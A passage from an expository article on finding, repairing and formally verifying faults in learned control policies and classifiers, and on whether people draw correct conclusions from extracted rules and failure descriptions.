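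Jain and colleagues also define a bug as a state from which the policy may fail although a safe alternative exists. In their example, a car turns a corner and, 27 steps later, accelerates toward a wall. The state at the corner is a bug because the policy went on to crash, even though turning the corner may have been sensible. If another object hits the car and no policy could have prevented it, there is no bug. In the table, the first three states are bugs, but only one decision is a fault.

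The definition is strict because it counts every possible outcome, however unlikely. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues point out that even crossing a road carries some risk of being hit by a meteorite. They suggest allowing a small probability of failure instead, but leave methods for finding such faults to future work.

### Finding the faulty decision

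Jain and colleagues look for faults in runs that fail. To produce such a run, they let the policy choose its actions but steer the random outcomes toward failure, using an estimate of how close each state is to failure. They then work backward from the end of the run. At each state, a search program looks for an alternative policy that would be safe from there. When a safe state comes directly before an unsafe one, the policy's decision in the safe state is a fault.

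The fault-finding algorithms were tested on neural policies for tasks such as moving a truck, balancing a pendulum and following a car. The best algorithm found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and almost always exactly one. A run can contain several faults because, after one mistake, a lucky outcome may return the system to a safe state, where the policy can make another.

The researchers also searched for alternatives that differ from the policy at most once in any run. When such an alternative exists, changing one decision is enough to avoid the failure, which gives engineers a rough idea of how much they need to repair. A considerable share of the bugs needed more than one change.

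The search requires a model that lists every possible outcome of every action. A simulator that returns one random outcome at a time can reveal failures, but it can't show that a bad outcome is impossible. For the warehouse, somebody would have to specify how far the robot might slide with each load on each type of floor. If the model leaves out oil spills, the search may classify an unsafe state as safe. The method also requires the state to be fully known, which is a problem for a robot that has only a camera.

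Even with a good model, the search may take too long. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) shows that the fastest method in the earlier experiments sometimes examines the same states repeatedly. In one family of problems, a task with d layers has 2d + 2 states but 2ᵈ paths through them, so 20 layers give 42 states and about a million paths. The paper's new algorithm starts with an existing policy and changes it only where it finds unsafe states. It was about as fast as the earlier method on the original problems and avoids the exponential growth on the difficult ones.

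These methods deal with safety failures. For a policy that is merely slow or inefficient, the tester has to show that a better plan exists. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann) calls designing such checks a major challenge.

### Repairing faults

Cascioli and colleagues add a repair step, but for policies made of decision trees instead of neural networks. They trained 20 trees to copy each neural policy. Every tree gives each action a score, and the policy takes the action with the highest total. To repair a fault, the method makes the smallest change to the leaf scores that gets the policy to choose a different action in the faulty state. It then searches for new faults and repeats. Changing a neural network this selectively is harder, because any weight may influence any decision.

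The table gives five of the results. "Unsafe starts" is the share of starting states from which the policy can fail. For comparison, the researchers also blocked each faulty action only in the exact state where they had found it.

| Task | Faults found | Unsafe starts before repair | After blocking exact states | After changing leaf scores | Runs that reach the goal, before and after changing leaf scores |
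|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aircraft-parts logistics | 203 | 100% | 79.1% | 0% | 85.0% → 100% |
| Truck on a one-way line | 11,349 | 100% | 95.3% | 1.2% | 0% → 98.8% |
| Truck on an icy two-way line | 989 | 100% | 99.2% | 0% | 17.2% → 13.8% |
| Stacking eight blocks | 15 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0% | 91.8% → 37.3% |
| Truck on an icy one-way line | 23 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88.2% → 90.9% |

Changing the leaf scores usually worked much better than blocking exact states, because one leaf covers many similar states. This suggests that faults often occur in groups of similar states, which a rule could describe. An engineer with a suitable model could label each decision as faulty or not, then fit a tree to those labels instead of to the outcomes of whole episodes. The resulting rules would describe where the policy makes its mistakes.

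In the last row's task, the truck may always slip past its packages on the ice, so no policy can guarantee safety and repair can't reduce the share of unsafe starts. In the block-stacking task, the repaired policy avoided failure but often repeated a cycle of moves instead of finishing. The paper describes block stacking as the only exception to its finding that repair doesn't reduce success, but success also fell slightly on the icy two-way line. Formal verification confirmed that the repaired policy was safe on six of the benchmarks.

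### Testing a rule by changing the policy's actions

Without a complete model, an engineer can change what the policy does in the flagged situation and see whether the results improve. For example, the engineer could run 500 warehouse episodes with heavy loads on wet floors as usual, then 500 more with a lower speed limit. If failures fell from 40% to 5%, the robot's speed would be the likely mistake. If slowing down helped only before the robot reached the wet area, failure would probably be unavoidable once the robot was in the flagged state. If nothing helped, the task might be impossible, or the engineer might not have tried the right action.

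*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method that tests rules by making a policy follow them and checking whether its score rises. The rules describe which actions the policy takes or avoids, not when it fails. In the video game Pac-Man, one rule is that the policy avoids going north when there is a wall and no food in that direction. The same should hold for the other three directions, so LEGIBLE rotates the rule to cover them and enforces all four versions while the policy plays. A higher score suggests that the policy had learned the right behavior in one direction but not in the others.

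The researchers tested policies for six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. They counted a set of rules as revealing a weakness if enforcing it produced a statistically significant increase in average reward, at the 5% level. On average, 8% to 16% of the rule sets met this test in Pac-Man and 5% to 16% in the driving tasks. Because the researchers tried around 100 rule sets on most policies, a few would have passed by chance. The lowest driving result, 5%, is therefore weak evidence, while 16% is harder to explain by chance alone.

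Random rules rarely helped in Pac-Man, but they revealed more weaknesses than LEGIBLE's rules in three of the five driving tasks. In the highway-merging task, for example, 24% of random rule sets improved the reward, compared with 16% of LEGIBLE's. An improvement therefore shows that the policy could have acted better, but it doesn't prove that the policy fell short because it hadn't learned the symmetry.

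Tappler and colleagues also combined the rule sets that had helped. In one driving task, this raised the average reward from 48.1 to 193.8, while training the policy for twice as long raised it only to 74.3. On the largest Pac-Man level, the combined rules raised the reward from 1,591 to 2,014, and longer training didn't help. The lost reward was therefore avoidable. But the rules applied throughout each episode, so the total reward doesn't show which changed decisions raised it.

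### Checking a suspected shortcut on the original model

A tree can also suggest why a model makes its decisions, and engineers can test this by changing the model's inputs. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) did so in *AI/ML for Network Security* with a tool called Trustee, which fits many trees to a model's answers, prunes them to the branches that cover the most cases, and selects the tree that agrees best with the others. An expert then looks for shortcuts, meaning features that predict the right answer in the training data but have little to do with the real task.

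The first model was a neural network that distinguished VPN traffic, which passes through an encrypted private connection, from other traffic. Trustee's tree reproduced all of the network's decisions on the test data by checking just three bytes, none of which had anything to do with encryption. Most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that all the other recordings had, so the same byte position held different kinds of information in the two groups.

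To check this, the researchers changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to look like those in other traffic. According to the tree, the network should then have misclassified every VPN sample. Instead, the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 0.955. The tree had perfect fidelity on the original data, but it was wrong that the network needed those three bytes to identify VPN traffic.

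The broader suspicion was correct, though. When the researchers altered more of the header, the network's F1 score fell step by step:

| Bytes changed | Network's F1 score |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.955 |
| The three bytes in the tree | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The network could use several shortcuts, but the tree showed only one, so removing those three bytes from the input would not have fixed the problem.

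The second model was a random forest that detected 13 types of network attack, including Heartbleed, which tricks a server into sending back data from its memory. The tree separated Heartbleed from everything else by the size of the largest packet the server sent. When Jacobs and colleagues removed this feature, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well, because the attacker in the training data never closed the connection between messages.

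They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks in which the attacker closed the connection after receiving the data. The forest missed all of them, which confirmed that it couldn't recognize a simple variation of the attack. The result also contradicted the tree's main rule. The packets were about as large as before, so by that rule the forest should still have detected the attacks.

The third model detected attacks from the individual bits of each packet. Its tree relied on the time-to-live field, which limits how many times routers may pass a packet on. In the training data, attacks came from outside the network and harmless traffic from inside, so this field was enough to tell them apart. The researchers repeatedly removed prominent fields, including this one, and retrained the model. With only one field left, the F1 score was still 0.990. This showed that the data contained many shortcuts,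 but the evidence came from retrained models, not the original.

Jacobs and colleagues tested the original model on about 12 hours of traffic from a university campus. Its average F1 score fell to 0.282. It identified none of the 1,344 attempts to overload a server and only 14% of the port scans, in which an attacker looks for open entry points. The tree helped explain the missed port scans. It recognized scans by the absence of a second packet, but most scans on the campus included one. Campus traffic also differed from the training data in many other ways, so this test can't show how much of the drop came from any one shortcut.

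Most of the models in the study were classifiers. The exception was Pensieve, a learned policy that adjusts the quality of streamed video to the speed of the connection. Based on Trustee's tree, the paper lists poor performance in unfamiliar conditions only as a potential problem for Pensieve. To confirm it, a tester would have to create those conditions and run the policy itself.

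## Can a rule be proved true of the network?

A test measures how often a rule holds on the inputs tried, while a proof shows that it holds for every input that meets the rule's conditions. Engineers can sometimes prove rules about a policy's actions because a trained network is a fixed calculation, which can be written in a few lines if the network is very small.

### A check by hand

Suppose a policy receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and turns left when

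max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 > 0

The function max(0, …), known as ReLU, keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. It is a common building block of neural networks, so this policy is a network with a single hidden neuron. An engineer wants to prove the rule "if x₁ is at most 0.6 and x₂ is at least 0.2, the policy does not turn left".

If x₁ is no larger than x₂, the neuron gives 0 and the result is −0.5. If x₁ is larger, the neuron gives x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 under the rule's conditions, so the result is at most −0.1. The policy doesn't turn left in either case, so the rule holds for every input that meets its conditions.

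If the limit on x₂ is lowered from 0.2 to 0.05, a single counterexample disproves the new rule. With x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.05, the result is 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05, and the policy turns left.

Random testing could easily have missed it, because the inputs that break the new rule form a small triangle covering about 0.2% of the region the rule describes. A test of 300 random inputs from that region would have about a 52% chance of finding no counterexample. A rule that holds for 99.8% of inputs may be good enough to predict the policy's next move, but it doesn't justify claiming that the policy never turns left there.

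Verification programs split larger networks into cases in the same way. In each case, the program assumes which neurons are active (those with positive input), which reduces the network to a set of linear formulas. It then checks whether any input fits those assumptions and meets the rule's conditions but violates its conclusion. The number of possible cases doubles with each neuron, reaching about a million for 20 neurons, although a good program can rule out many cases together.

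### How hard the check can get

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, examines how difficult such checks are in general. A rule in this sense has a condition on the network's input and a conclusion about its output. The paper covers four types:

- **Propositional rules** combine ranges for single features, such as "load over 20 kg and speed over 1 m/s". Each path through an ordinary tree gives one.
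- **Oblique rules** can also use weighted sums of features, as ORCAID's slanted splits do.
- **M-of-N rules** count how many conditions on a list are true, like TREPAN's "at least two of these three".
- **Monotonicity rules** compare two inputs. For example, if the robot brakes with one load, it also brakes with any heavier load at the same speed.

For each type, Wurm asks whether a given network obeys the rules, whether the rules are consistent, and whether they are exhaustive. A set of rules is consistent if some network could obey all of them, and exhaustive if it allows at most one output for each input. The table gives the results for ReLU networks.

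| Question | Propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules | Monotonicity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network obey the rules? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Are the rules consistent? | co-NP-hard | Always yes |
| Are the rules exhaustive? | co-NP-hard | Always no |

For a co-NP-complete problem, a program can quickly confirm a counterexample once it has one, but every known method for showing that none exists takes exponentially long in the worst case. A co-NP-hard problem is at least as difficult. To prove the first result, Wurm builds a network that evaluates a logical formula. The rule "the output stays below 1" is true of that network only if no combination of true and false values makes the formula true, so a fast rule checker would also solve a well-known hard problem in logic. The answers for monotonicity rules are simple because any network with a constant output satisfies all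 of them.

These are worst cases, and Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that programs often solve large problems of this kind in practice. Better algorithms and hardware have made one important class of solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

Running times can still vary greatly. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* reports a test of how far the seven input numbers of a Pong-playing network could change before the network chose a different action. The verification tool Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four game states, and had not finished a fifth after an hour. The same calculation for a tree took under three seconds per state. When a check runs out of time, the engineer doesn't know whether the rule is true.

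The rules from a single tree are always consistent with each other, because each input follows only one path, but all of them may still be wrong about the network.

Wurm also proves that a finite set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules can determine a ReLU network's output only if that output is constant. If the output varies, there is a small region where it varies and where each rule's condition is either true throughout or false throughout. Rearranging the outputs slightly within that region gives a new network that still obeys every rule.

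This limit matters for policies with continuous actions, such as the torque at a joint. The rule "If the load is over 20 kg, the torque is between 2 and 3" allows any torque in that range. Rules can still determine a choice between separate actions. In the hand-worked example, "turn left if x₁ − x₂ is more than 0.5, and otherwise do not" determines the action for every input. ORCAID's leaves also avoid the limit, because their formulas calculate the action from the input.

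### Converting the whole network into a tree

An engineer can convert a ReLU network into a tree that gives the same output for every input, rather than check rules one at a time. Each node tests whether a particular neuron is active. For the hand-worked policy, the root tests whether x₁ is larger than x₂. If not, the policy doesn't turn left. If so, a second node tests whether x₁ − x₂ is more than 0.5.

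The difficulty is the tree's size, since a network with n hidden neurons may need up to 2ⁿ paths. Logemann and Veith, in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, use an algorithm called NN2EQCDT that removes unnecessary paths while it builds the tree. It works through the network layer by layer and rewrites each neuron's condition in terms of the original inputs. Before adding a node, it checks whether any input within the known limits could satisfy all the conditions on that path. If none could, it leaves the node out. If x₁ were at most 0.6 and x₂ at least 0.2, the tree for the hand-worked policy would shrink to one leaf, "do not turn left".

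This kind of pruning loses nothing within the stated limits. Logemann and Veith applied the algorithm to a controller that kept voltages in a simulated power grid close to their target. The result had only two regions, and almost all the simulated data fell into one of them. In that region, the network calculated each of its two outputs as a weighted sum of ten voltages. They had limited the inputs to the range of the simulated data, so this description doesn't cover voltages outside that range.

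Even a small exact tree can be hard to read because its conditions use weighted sums of many features. Logemann and Veith therefore also describe each region by the largest box that fits inside it, which gives a separate range for each feature. Every input in the box belongs to the region, but the box can leave out much of the region. In their two-dimensional illustration, it covers 59.4%.

Another algorithm, RENTT, builds only the paths that training data follow. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, found that its running time grew roughly with the number of hidden neurons to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for an earlier method. They describe the trees as "possibly too complex to understand" and calculate the importance of each feature instead. The tree matches the network up to rounding on the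 paths RENTT has built, but proving a rule for every input in a region would also require the paths that no training case followed. RENTT can add these later if given inputs that follow them.

*NN2Rules* shortens exact rule lists in a similar way, keeping only the rules that apply to at least one training case. Its networks had just nine hidden neurons, six in one layer and three in the next.

| Dataset | Rules in the exact list | Rules in the short list | Fidelity of the short list | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
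|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adult Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

For Nursery, the short list matches the network on 98.5% of all test cases but on only about half of the cases the network gets wrong, which are the ones an overseer most needs to understand. The low scores for Nursery and Cars are rough because the networks were wrong on only 1.2% and 3.8% of the test cases, respectively.

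### One tree for a whole forest

A forest of decision trees is easier to convert than a network because it already consists of cut-offs. These cut-offs divide the possible inputs into a grid of boxes, and the forest gives a single answer throughout each box. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree that gives the same answers as the forest for every input. The algorithm compares possible splits of the grid, stores the best solution for each part, and stops splitting wherever all the boxes have the same answer.

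They tried it on forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves. The table gives the average number of leaves for three of the six datasets and for all six together.

| Dataset | Forest, all trees together | Equivalent tree with the smallest depth | After pruning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 79.0 |
| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 13.2 |
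| Average of all six | 51.2 | 567.0 | 32.8 |

The equivalent tree for pulsars is smaller than the forest, but on average it has about 11 times as many leaves. When the algorithm minimized the number of leaves instead of the depth, the tree still averaged 227.1 leaves. Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest tree and checking that a tree matches the forest everywhere are both NP-hard. Their algorithm's running time grew exponentially with the number of features.

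Pruning makes the trees readable again by removing any split that has no training cases on one side. Average accuracy hardly changed (80.4% before and 80.3% after), but the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the network. Some of the removed regions are impossible, such as a pregnant man in medical data, but others are only rare, such as a heavy load on a wet floor when the training log has no such episode. An engineer can keep the guarantee by removing only the combinations that can't occur.

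### Does a proof about the tree cover the network?

If a tree and a network are equivalent, any proof about the actions of one applies to the other. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees*, use this to speed up verification. They convert a network into an exactly equivalent tree, verify the tree, and leave the network in control. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times as fast as verifying the network on Mountain Car and twice as fast on Cart-Pole. The tree doesn't have to be readable, since only a program has to process it.

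Most extracted trees only approximate the network. An engineer may prove that such a tree always brakes near a shelf, but the network may still keep its speed in some of those states. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a mismatch in a language model. The researchers described part of the model with a short program, then compared the two on a limited set of possible inputs. In one case, that part of the model chose a single quotation mark where the program chose a double one. The paper concludes that agreement on a dataset is not enough to establish equivalence.

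A proof can still carry over if the engineer can limit how often the tree and the network disagree. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* gives this bound:

network's failure probability ≤ tree's failure probability + H × ε

Here H is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the share of steps on which the two disagree. If both start in the same state and meet the same random events, their runs are identical until they first disagree. Their outcomes can therefore differ only if they disagree at least once, and the chance of that is at most H × ε.

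The bound is often too loose to use. The study's trees disagreed with the networks on 2.1% of states. Over a ten-step episode, this adds 21 percentage points to the tree's failure probability. From 48 steps onwards, it adds more than 100, so the bound no longer excludes any failure probability. For the bound to add at most 0.1 percentage points over 200 steps, the tree could disagree on at most one step in 200,000. Showing this by sampling would take about 600,000 independent states without a disagreement. Testing the network itself would be easier, since 3,000 independent episodes without a failure support a limit of 0.1% on its failure probability.

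The study also ran the networks for 10,000 episodes to see how well the results carried over from the trees. For safety properties, the networks' probabilities differed from the trees' by at most 0.6 percentage points, far less than the bound allows. For properties about cooperation and completing tasks, the difference reached 4.4 points. This is probably because 68% of the disagreements were in crowded areas and only 7% were in states close to a collision. These runs are good evidence about the networks, but they are only a sample, and a difference of 0.6 points would matter if the permitted failure rate were 0.1%.

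Some methods base their guarantees on sampled inputs. The method in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) accepts an extracted model if it disagrees with the network on few enough random inputs. The guarantee covers average fidelity on inputs from the same source, and the paper states that this is not exact equivalence. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) derives limits on a network's error from a simpler model's error and the disagreement between the two, measured on a small set of new inputs that don't need labels. Both approaches limit only averages, so most of the disagreements could still occur in rare states.

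Better proof-writing tools don't remove the gap between an extracted controller and the network it came from. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to generate proofs of exact equivalence for controllers extracted from networks. The proofs hold for any length. Extending them to the trained networks requires further assumptions about how the networks behave, and the paper states that no finite number of experiments can establish those assumptions.

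### Putting the tree in control

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* proposes deploying the tree instead of the network. This removes the transfer problem, because any proof about the tree then applies directly to the controller.

One of the paper's examples is a simplified game of Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a ball from getting past. VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. The researchers then tried to prove that it would never lose, but the verification program found a counterexample. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

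The researchers found they could fix this either by adding a node at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in that situation or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, the program proved in under five seconds that the tree would never lose. The original network didn't have this fault, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had others, so the proof for the repaired tree is no reason to approve the network.

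Deploying the tree did not reduce reward on Pong, the simplified game, or Cart-Pole, and reduced it by about 4% on the simulated running robot. The loss can be far larger. In ORCAID's tests on the double pendulum, the ordinary tree lost almost all of the network's return.

### From actions to failures

All the rules that Wurm considers end in a statement about the network's output, whereas a failure rule also depends on the environment.

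Suppose an engineer has proved that the warehouse robot brakes whenever a shelf is less than 6 meters away. As in the earlier example, the robot moves 2 meters per step and needs 3 meters to stop. If it starts at least 6 meters away, it begins to brake at least 4 meters from the shelf, so it can't hit it. On a wet floor, the stopping distance grows to 5 meters. The robot can still begin to brake at 4 meters, in which case it crashes even though the rule about braking is still true.

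Proving that failures can't happen requires a set of starting states, a definition of failure and a model of how the environment responds to each action. Jain and colleagues' search for faults requires the same three things. The Pong researchers knew exactly how the ball moved in their simplified game. They proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, so the same argument repeats indefinitely. They had no such model for the real Atari game, so they couldn't prove that the tree would never lose. They could only calculate how much the inputs would have to change before the tree chose a different action.

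The paper's safety proof for Cart-Pole covers only the first ten steps of an episode. The proof is also weaker because it replaces the true physics with a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is almost upright. The paper also reports that a perfect score of 200 didn't make a controller stable, because the score requires only that the pole stay above a certain height. Neither the first tree nor its network was certain to bring the pole back to rest.

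The robot's sensors are another limit, because a proof covers only the numbers the network receives. If the distance sensor reports 7 meters when the shelf is 4 meters away, the proved rule about braking doesn't apply. For a policy that sees only pixels, an engineer can't state the rule "if a person is ahead, the robot brakes" without defining which images show a person. The Pong tree avoided this by using positions and speeds extracted from the images, so a proof about the tree doesn't cover errors in extracting them.

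The warehouse rule "heavy load and wet floor" is also false as a universal statement, since the robot succeeds in 60% of the episodes the rule flags. With a suitable model, an engineer could instead try to prove an upper limit on the probability of failure, as the multi-agent study did for its trees. A manager who wants the robot to work unsupervised in the unflagged episodes would need such a limit for them. No one could prove that these episodes never fail, because 400 of them do, but the counterexamples from an attempt would give testers new cases to examine.

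## Do people draw correct conclusions from failure descriptions?

Even an accurate rule can mislead someone who reads too much into it. An operator who knows that the warehouse robot often fails with heavy loads on wet floors might conclude that wet floors are dangerous at any load, or that all other episodes are safe. Most experiments on how people understand and use failure descriptions studied classifiers rather than policies, and the most direct one gave people groups of images instead of rules.

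### Describing where an image model fails

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether slice discovery tools help people find a model's weaknesses. These tools group similar images that the model often gets wrong, and a person then has to work out what the images have in common. The model detected objects in everyday photographs. The researchers chose five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and counted an image as an error if the model missed the object.

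The study compared two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, with a baseline that randomly picked images the model had missed. Each method produced four groups of images for each of five objects, for a total of 60 groups. The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning, and each saw 12 groups. For each group, they looked at 20 images with the errors marked, wrote a hypothesis about where the model does badly, such as "broccoli on pizza", and selected the images that matched it. Three participants saw each group, so the study collected 180 hypotheses.

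To check a hypothesis, the researchers searched the dataset for up to 40 photographs that matched it. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photographs of the same object. They found enough matching photographs, at least 15, for 136 of the 180 hypotheses. Of those 136 hypotheses, 70 (51%) were correct.

| How the images were chosen | Correct hypotheses | Approximate 95% interval | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
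|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Domino | 73% | 60–86% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 34–64% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 22–48% | 8.8 |

The intervals are based on the paper's standard errors. They are probably too narrow, because they treat the hypotheses as independent even though each participant wrote 12. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

Domino clearly helped, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses based on its groups were still wrong by this standard. Some of these may have been nearly right, since a description of a 15-point drop in accuracy would count as incorrect. With as few as 15 photographs, the measured accuracy could also easily be off by 10 points, so some verdicts must have been due to chance.

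### A description can fit the images and be false of the model

Earlier evaluations of these tools often assumed that a group is useful if people can find a description that fits most of its images. Johnson and colleagues found no support for this assumption. For hypotheses based on the two tools, the number of images that fitted was not significantly correlated with the drop in accuracy (0.08) or with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). Hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on the tools.

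They attribute this to how the tools choose images. A tool that looks for groups with many errors may select errors from a larger set and leave out most of the successes. Suppose a dataset contains 200 photographs of trains in snow, and the model misses the train in 50 of them, about the same rate as for trains in general. The tool might select 20 of these photographs, 16 of which the model got wrong. The description "trains in snow" fits every image in the group, but the model has no particular difficulty with snow.

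Several participants wanted to see more images than the 20 in the group, and one wanted the extra images to check how good a description was. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also look for counterexamples, meaning images that match the description but the model gets right.

Newer tools can have the same problem. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for networks that first predict recognizable properties of an image, such as a bird's size, and then predict the class from those properties alone. The tool groups misclassified images by the properties behind the errors. This connects each description to the network's own calculation, whereas many older tools take descriptions from a separate language model, which can be misleading. On bird photographs with two known problem categories, an average of 83% of the most typical images in the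 best-matching groups came from the right category, compared with 62% for Domino.

However, the groups contain only errors. The network correctly classified about 80% of land birds photographed against water, one of the problem categories, but someone who saw only the errors could easily conclude that it usually misclassifies these birds. The 83% figure measures how well the tool recovers known categories, not what readers would conclude from the groups.

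Johnson and colleagues also found that people interpreted the same images differently. Domino and PlaneSpot produced 40 groups of images. All three participants' descriptions had the same meaning for only 10 groups (25%), and all three differed for 12 (30%). Engineers who rely on one colleague's reading of a set of failures may therefore collect new training data for the wrong problem.

### What a written rule settles

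A tree avoids some disagreement about which episodes a description covers because its conditions are already in words and numbers. "Load over 20 kg and wet floor" picks out the same episodes for every reader, while "heavy load" might mean 20 kg to one person and 35 kg to another.

The conditions also determine which episodes belong to the leaf, so the leaf can't leave out successes that meet them. The warehouse leaf contains all 900 successes that meet its conditions as well as the 600 failures. The algorithm may still have chosen those conditions because of chance patterns in the log, but an engineer can check this by collecting new episodes that meet them.

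Checking a free-form description is harder. Johnson and colleagues used an image-search model to find photographs that matched each description. In a small test with five descriptions, the model being tested detected the object in 47% of the photographs found by one search method and 30% of those found by another. The study's main findings held with both methods, but someone checking a single hypothesis could reach a different conclusion with a different search method.

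Readers can still draw wrong conclusions when the wording is fixed. A manager may assume that most flagged episodes fail, when 60% of them succeed. An engineer may infer that the wheels slip on water, when the cause is something else that happens on wet evenings. Another extraction might also have produced a different rule. And some rules, such as Barlow's, have no clear wording until someone interprets their features, which raises the same difficulties that Johnson's participants had.

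The study did not test written rules, so its 51% figure doesn't apply to them. But the study does show that a neat description needs to be checked against the model even when people are confident in it.

### Following a tree is not the same as predicting the policy

User studies of policy surrogates have sometimes tested a much easier skill, which is working out what action the surrogate would choose. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, 30 people trained in reinforcement learning received Ms. Pac-Man game states and a decision tree extracted from a policy. In four trials, they worked out which action the tree would choose. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's action, not the original policy's. They also recorded response times and asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

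The task mostly required participants to compare numbers. The tree's unnamed features came from a neural network that processed the screen. At the root, for example, a participant had to check whether feature 12 was at most 14,173.283. Someone could answer every question correctly without knowing where Ms. Pac-Man or the ghosts were.

The later ReShap paper by Qian and colleagues builds its tree from recorded states instead of the earlier method's 36 calculated boundary points between actions. But its user study, with 50 participants, used the same task and again scored answers against the tree. It is also unclear which tree these participants saw. The four published questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, many of them in the thousands. These fit the earlier paper's tree, whereas the example path through ReShap's tree tests features 13, 7 and 11, with cut-offs of about 20 or less.

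A reader who follows a tree well can predict the policy only as well as the tree does. Suppose there are two possible actions, a reader works out the tree's action correctly in 95% of states, and the tree agrees with the policy in 80%. If the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the tree's, the reader predicts the policy correctly in

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77% of states.

The second term covers the states where the reader misreads the tree and happens to name the policy's action. A reader who follows the tree perfectly is always wrong about the policy's action in states where the tree and the policy disagree.

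Trust ratings are similarly limited, because whether a rating of 4 out of 5 is justified depends on how well the policy performs, and participants in these studies rated the tree. Neither study had a group predict actions without a tree, so neither can show how much the tree helps. Participants also did not have to predict failures.

### Learning when to override an AI

People who work with an AI can learn from experience when to overrule it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with a game in which online workers decide whether objects on an assembly line are defective. A simulated AI recommends an answer. The worker can accept it, or press a button that finds the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16. If p is the chance that the AI is right, accepting pays on average only if

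4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, or p > 80%.

Nobody told the workers when the AI would fail, so they had to work it out from the results. One worker played with an AI that failed on every small circle. The worker first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then on small blue ones too, and treated all small circles alike only after about 45 rounds.

The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game and removed the lowest-scoring quarter to filter out careless answers. The results may therefore make the task look easier than it is.

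Workers scored higher when one combination of features, such as red and square, caused all the errors than when two combinations did. Scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features. With the number of features held constant, however, scores rose when the combination included more conditions. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors being more specific. These results suggest that the number of separate failure rules in a tree may matter more to readers than the length of each rule.

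Workers' choices depended heavily on how consistent the AI's errors were. In some versions, the AI was wrong only on objects with the critical combination, and on just 85% or 70% of those. The share of workers who chose the best action still rose over time and reached 100%, although random successes made it harder for workers to trust the AI. In another version, the AI was wrong on 85% of objects with the combination and 15% of the others, and the share stayed close to 50% throughout.

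The payments may explain part of that result. When the AI made no errors outside the combination, workers earned 4 cents each time they accepted its advice there. When it was wrong 15% of the time, they earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so they gained little by learning the pattern.

The warehouse robot also fails both in episodes that its rule flags (40% of them) and in the others (0.4%). These rates are too different from those in the game for the 50% figure to apply, but an operator would have even more trouble finding the pattern from experience. In 200 ordinary episodes, the operator would see about three with a heavy load on a wet floor and about two failures, one of them probably without that combination. A written rule is useful here because it draws on far more episodes than any one person will see.

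People's experience with a model can also mislead them after an update. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) reports earlier experiments in which a more accurate model could make a team perform worse, because the new model failed on cases where people had learned to trust the old one. Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right.

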